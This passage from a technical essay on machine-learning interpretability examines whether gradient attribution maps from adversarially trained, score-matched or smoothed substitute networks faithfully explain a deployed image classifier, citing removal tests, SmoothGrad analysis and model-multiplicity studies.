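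A map that highlights the tumour might misrepresent what the network used. Earlier work showed that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from other parts of the image, partly because the type is related to which slice of the brain was selected. If a network relies on such clues, a faithful map should highlight them. For pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, but the brightest point of the map fell within the tumour in less than 13% of cases. The localisation scores don't show whether the network used other evidence or Grad-CAM missed the evidence it used.

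Akter and colleagues' results undermine the common practice of presenting better localisation as better faithfulness. The same objection applies to comparisons with human clicks or gaze. The study used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, so it does not show that the consistency term is useless.

### Gradient penalties and score matching

Almost all of this evidence comes from adversarial training, but Srinivas and Fleuret recommend score matching or a gradient-norm penalty. In the closest later test of a direct penalty, Gong and colleagues added one to ordinary training, compared the maps visually, and found that the penalty failed to produce structured maps. Srinivas and Fleuret had found the opposite with their own penalty, based partly on visual inspection. Neither comparison included DiffROAR or images with a known answer. For score matching, the main evidence on faithfulness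 is still Srinivas and Fleuret's original removal tests.

For small attacks, adversarial training is close to a gradient penalty, so a penalty may share some of its benefits, but the ten-number example suggests one difference. When each classifier is scaled to give the signal a score of 1, the squared gradient is 5 for the plain sum, 2.25 with thresholds at 1/3, and 1.02 with thresholds at 0.01. A penalty measured at the training examples therefore favours thresholds, which could stop the leak, but it also pushes them as low as possible. With thresholds at 0.01, slightly larger changes at the empty positions would switch their units back on and bring the leak back. Adversarial training needs thresholds large enough to withstand the attack, so its maps should stay clean over a wider range of inputs.

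Perfect score matching would do worse in this example if the target were a single logit. Suppose that every number also receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each logit equals the log-density of its class. Near a typical example, the gradient of the correct logit at each position is about −100 times the noise there. The map would show random values at all ten positions, including the five that never carry a signal, and would not distinguish the position that does carry one.

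The difference between the two logits gives a much better map. At an example without noise, its gradient is about 100 at the signal, 25 at each of the other four relevant positions, and zero elsewhere. This classifier is the best possible one, but some leakage remains because the nearest examples of the other class have their signal in a different position.

A small experiment on BlockMNIST could test whether real networks behave in these ways. Researchers could train the same architecture separately with ordinary training, adversarial training, a gradient penalty and score matching, then measure how much of each attribution map falls on the irrelevant block. Computing each map for both a single logit and the log-odds would separate the effect of the training from the effect of the target being explained.

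## Can a specially trained model explain the model in use?

There are two ways to use a model trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. One is to deploy it in place of the old model and explain its predictions with its own gradients. The other is to keep the old model for predictions and explain them with the new model's gradients.

If the specially trained model replaces the one in use, its maps describe the function that makes the predictions. Accuracy may fall, however, and individual predictions will change. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the score-matched network was 5.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one, so their predictions must have differed on at least 5.8% of the test images. The new model's maps also cannot explain decisions that the old model has already made.

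Using a specially trained model's gradients to explain the model in use avoids these drawbacks, but those gradients are derivatives of a different function. The resulting attribution map does not depend on the model in use at all, so it would fail the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues.

### The borrowed-gradient experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret took logit gradients from four networks (ordinary, score-matched, anti-score-matched and gradient-penalised) and used each set to rank the pixels of the same images. They then replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value. They used only the ordinary network to classify the resulting images, so that the robustness of some networks would not distort the removal test.

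The ordinary network stayed more accurate with the rankings from the score-matched and penalised networks than with the ranking from its own gradients. It was least accurate with the anti-score-matched network's ranking. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks explain the ordinary network better than its own gradients do.

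The experiment does show that the borrowed rankings were better at identifying pixels that could be removed with little effect on the ordinary network. One possible reason is that the penalised network leaves out small, rapid ripples like the one in the earlier example. Suppose the ordinary network's score is x₁ + 0.001 sin(10,000x₂). Its own gradient can rank x₂ above x₁, even though deleting x₂ changes the score by at most 0.002. A penalised network might learn just x₁ and correctly rank x₂ last. When two models differ only in such ripples, the borrowed gradient is more useful.

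However, a borrowed map can also do best on this test without showing a serious flaw in the model. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has the score x₁ + 4x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The object in the photograph determines x₁, which is 1 or −1, and x₂ is 1 if the photograph has a watermark and 0 otherwise. A substitute trained on photographs without watermarks has the score x₁.

On a photograph without a watermark, the classifier's own gradient, (1, 4), ranks x₁ as less important. Setting x₁ to its average of zero makes the score zero, which favors neither answer. The substitute's gradient, (1, 0), ranks x₂ as less important, and deleting x₂ changes nothing. The substitute's gradient therefore gets the better removal score. But if a photograph has x₁ = −1 and a watermark, the score is 3, and the classifier outputs "yes" only because of the watermark. The substitute's gradient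 still ranks x₁ as more important, even though x₁ counted against that answer.

Testing on more images might not expose the problem. If one photograph in a hundred has a watermark, a map that fails on every watermarked photograph loses at most one percentage point of measured accuracy.

### Knowledge of the images

One can often find pixels that are safe to delete without knowing anything about the classifier. Replacing a pixel with the image's mean value hardly changes the image if the pixel was already close to that value, and a plain background is usually less important than the object in front of it. A network whose gradients follow the structure of photographs could therefore do well, whichever classifier it is supposed to explain.

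Hooker and colleagues found that a related test distinguishes poorly between methods. When they kept the highest-ranked pixels, deleted the rest and retrained the network, all the methods they compared scored within a narrow range. They concluded that choosing pixels to keep is easier than finding the pixels whose removal does the most damage. Srinivas and Fleuret's test also keeps the highest-ranked pixels, so it may share some of this weakness, although its results may vary more because it doesn't retrain the network.

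The texture of an attribution map, meaning how much neighbouring values differ, can also affect its score. Song and colleagues found that this property accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods in the remove-and-retrain test, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. Blurring the maps also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce such confounds.

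Those tests deleted the highest-ranked pixels, so the results may not carry over directly. But a noisy ranking scatters the deletions across the image, which adds fine noise, and ordinary networks are very sensitive to noise. A smoother ranking deletes whole patches of background, which adds less noise. The penalised and score-matched networks had smoother gradients, so part of their advantage may come from this reduced noise.

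Research on masks gives more direct evidence that a map can succeed without describing a particular classifier. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained one network to produce masks that confuse a single fixed classifier. They trained another against both a classifier that kept learning from the masked images and earlier versions of that classifier. They tested both kinds of mask on 37 ImageNet classifiers.

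When the classifiers saw only the region a mask selected, all of them did better with the second kind of mask. When that region was deleted, most of them failed with the first kind, which was made for one classifier. Filling the hole from the surrounding pixels then restored much of their accuracy, but it did not help with the second kind. The masks made for one classifier had apparently exploited that classifier's weaknesses and left much of the object visible.

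The mask network worked almost as well on classes left out of its training. After training on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it failed to locate the object in 39.5% to 43.1% of images from groups of the other classes. A version trained on all the classes failed in 35.6% to 39.0%. A network can evidently learn where the useful parts of a photograph are without learning how a particular classifier uses them.

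*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) distinguishes masks that show which regions matter to a given classifier from masks that show which regions could matter to any classifier. Borrowed gradients may be closer to the second kind.

### Three controls

Srinivas and Fleuret do not report the controls needed to tell whether the penalised network's gradients reflect the images or the ordinary network. One control would use gradients from an unrelated robust classifier, such as one trained on other photographs with other classes. If its rankings did as well as the penalised network's, the success would have little to do with the ordinary network.

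The second control is an edge detector, like the one Hooker and colleagues included in their remove-and-retrain experiments. On all three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the edge detector. VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad clearly beat it, so the control is hard but possible to pass. Blurring the ordinary network's own map would be another easy comparison. If the blurred map matched the borrowed ones, smoothness would be enough to explain their advantage.

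The third control gives the model in use a known flaw that the substitute lacks. The watermarked networks of Yang and colleagues would be suitable, because a watermark alone can make them predict falsely. Researchers could compute the maps from the gradients of a clean, penalised network and check whether they highlight the watermark. The maps would probably not highlight it, except where it has strong edges. The result would be especially informative if the same maps still did well in a removal test on clean images.

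### SmoothGrad as a smoothed copy

SmoothGrad also explains a substitute, but it derives the substitute from the original network and needs no retraining. Suppose f is the chosen target, such as a logit, and u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging f over noisy copies of the input defines a smoothed function:

f_σ(x) = E f(x + u)

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

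∇f_σ(x) = E ∇f(x + u)

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from a finite number of noisy copies. Srinivas and colleagues therefore describe SmoothGrad maps as gradients of randomly smoothed models, and group them with the gradients of robust models, which also look sharper.

Smoothing multiplies a wave sin(mx) by exp(−m²σ²/2). With σ = 0.001, the ripple sin(10,000x) practically disappears, while the much slower wave sin(100x) keeps 99.5% of its height. The smoothed copy therefore keeps the original's broad behaviour, including broad flaws. In the watermark example, the score x₁ + 4x₂ is linear, so smoothing does not change it and SmoothGrad still returns (1, 4). This gives smoothing a major advantage over using gradients from a network that never had the flaw.

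Smoothing can still hide narrow flaws. Suppose a hidden trigger adds 4 to the score when one pixel has a value of 0.5, and the effect fades over about 0.01 on either side. After smoothing with σ = 0.1, the trigger adds only about 0.4. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) raises this concern about methods that smooth away background gradients, since the model may really be sensitive to those pixels.

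The smoothed copy may also make different predictions. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR image by a distance of about 5.5, while changing one value across its whole range moves it by 1. An ordinary network, unlike one trained on noisy images, has not learned to handle such changes. A derived substitute can fail badly, as the softplus replacement discussed earlier did on a ResNet-50. Changed predictions are easy to detect with SmoothGrad, because each gradient already requires a forward pass. The user can average the logits from those passes and compare the predicted class with the original model's.

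### Measuring what smoothing changes

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats many explanation methods as gradients of smoother substitutes. It defines the explanation gap between a network f and its substitute f̃ as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where the integral covers the data. A plain gradient has a gap of zero because it uses no substitute.

In many methods the substitute is not explicit, so the paper measures the gap indirectly. It treats each map as an image, splits it into coarse and fine patterns, and calculates their average spatial frequency, weighted by the strength of each pattern. Noisier maps have a higher average. The paper uses the absolute difference between a method's average and the plain gradient's as a proxy for the gap.

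The table shows these averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The two small convolutional networks differ in their activation function.

| Network and images | Average frequency of plain gradient | Change with SmoothGrad | Change with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Small network with softplus, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
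| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.130 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad changed the average by about 27% for the small ReLU network but by less than 3% for the softplus version. The softplus network's plain gradient was also simpler than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, which had an average of 0.286. This is a good reason to deploy a smoother network if people need simple maps, because the map is then the network's own gradient. But smoother activations lowered accuracy in longer training runs. The main comparison on Imagenette stopped training at 60% validation accuracy, so it is weak evidence of how the best networks would compare.

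The average frequency is a weak measure of faithfulness. Mirroring a map from left to right leaves the average unchanged, even though the map now highlights the wrong side of the photograph. The paper presents it as an advantage that shifts and rotations don't affect the measure, but an explanation has to put the important pixels in the right place. A map from a substitute model could score perfectly just by being as grainy as the original network's gradient. SmoothGrad doesn't need this proxy, because its map is the substitute's gradient and the user can subtract it directly from the plain gradient.

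Even the full gap measures only the distance from the plain gradient, which may itself be a poor explanation. Removing the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) changes the score by at most 0.001 but creates an average squared gap of 50. That is larger than the squared gap of 16 created by removing the watermark term 4x₂, even though the watermark term can reverse the prediction. A better test of a substitute would compare its output with the original's after large, realistic changes to the image.

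### How far equally accurate models disagree

Models with the same accuracy can rely on different evidence, so an explanation borrowed from one may not fit another. Żołna and colleagues illustrate this with images that each consist of two identical pictures side by side. One classifier can use only the left picture and another only the right, with exactly the same loss, so each would need a different map. A removal test would catch a borrowed map in this extreme case, because it would delete the half that the model in use relies on. Real photographs contain less obvious repetition, so differences between models are likely to be partial and harder to detect.

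*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, reports that such models often give conflicting feature attributions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. In one example, a feature ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another with nearly identical accuracy.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied how much disagreement comes from chance events in training. They trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. The networks in a group differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the data, only in the units that dropout switched off at random, or in all three. They then selected the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best in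 the group, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 86% accuracy, with very little spread. Yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the selected networks predicted different classes. This figure overstates the typical disagreement, because an image counts even if only one network out of as many as 100 differs. Still, replacing a model with an equally accurate one can change individual decisions.

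Apicella and colleagues compared the gradient maps of two networks only when both predicted the same class for an input. They measured how many of the highest-ranked features the two maps shared. On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest. On images, the source of randomness mattered less, and the overlap hardly changed with the accuracy limit. Choosing a substitute whose accuracy is closer to the original's would therefore probably not make their maps much more similar.

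Part of the disagreement on tabular data may be unrelated to the networks' predictions. The learning rate there was only 0.001, so by the decay formula of Kunin and colleagues, at least 98% of the initial average of the class weights would remain after training. If the maps came from logits, this remainder would differ between networks with different initial weights, changing every logit gradient but not the probabilities. Repeating the comparison with log-odds would remove this effect, but probably not all the disagreement, since the networks also differ in their predictions for other inputs.

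Two conflicting attribution maps may both be correct for their own networks, so gradients from a specially trained model can explain that model accurately without explaining the one in use. Apicella and colleagues advise against treating models as interchangeable just because they are similarly accurate, and recommend comparing both their predictions and their attributions.

### Checks for a substitute

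Before using a substitute's gradients to explain another model, a practitioner should make four checks:

1. Compare the two models' outputs on the image in question and on altered versions of it. Cover the same regions for both models and compare the changes in the log-odds of the same class. Agreement on the original image alone is not enough.
2. Run a removal test on the model in use, scored by probability or accuracy. The borrowed map should beat the model's own gradient, a blurred version of that gradient, an edge detector and a map from an unrelated robust classifier. It should do so both when deleting the lowest-ranked pixels and when deleting the highest-ranked ones.
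3. Add a known flaw to a copy of the model in use, then repeat the whole procedure for producing the substitute. The new map should reveal the flaw on images that trigger it.
4. Train several substitutes from different initial weights. If their maps disagree, show the variation between them instead of choosing one.

A substitute trained only on the original labels cannot pass the third check, because the altered model plays no part in its training. It would be more promising to train the substitute to reproduce the model's probabilities, as Baehrens and colleagues did with their imitation classifier, and to add a gradient penalty. The substitute could learn the flaw only if the training images included examples that trigger it, and nobody can be sure they do when the flaw is unknown.

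If a substitute fails these checks, its map can still suggest which regions to investigate. The practitioner can then measure how covering those regions changes the probabilities produced by the model in use.
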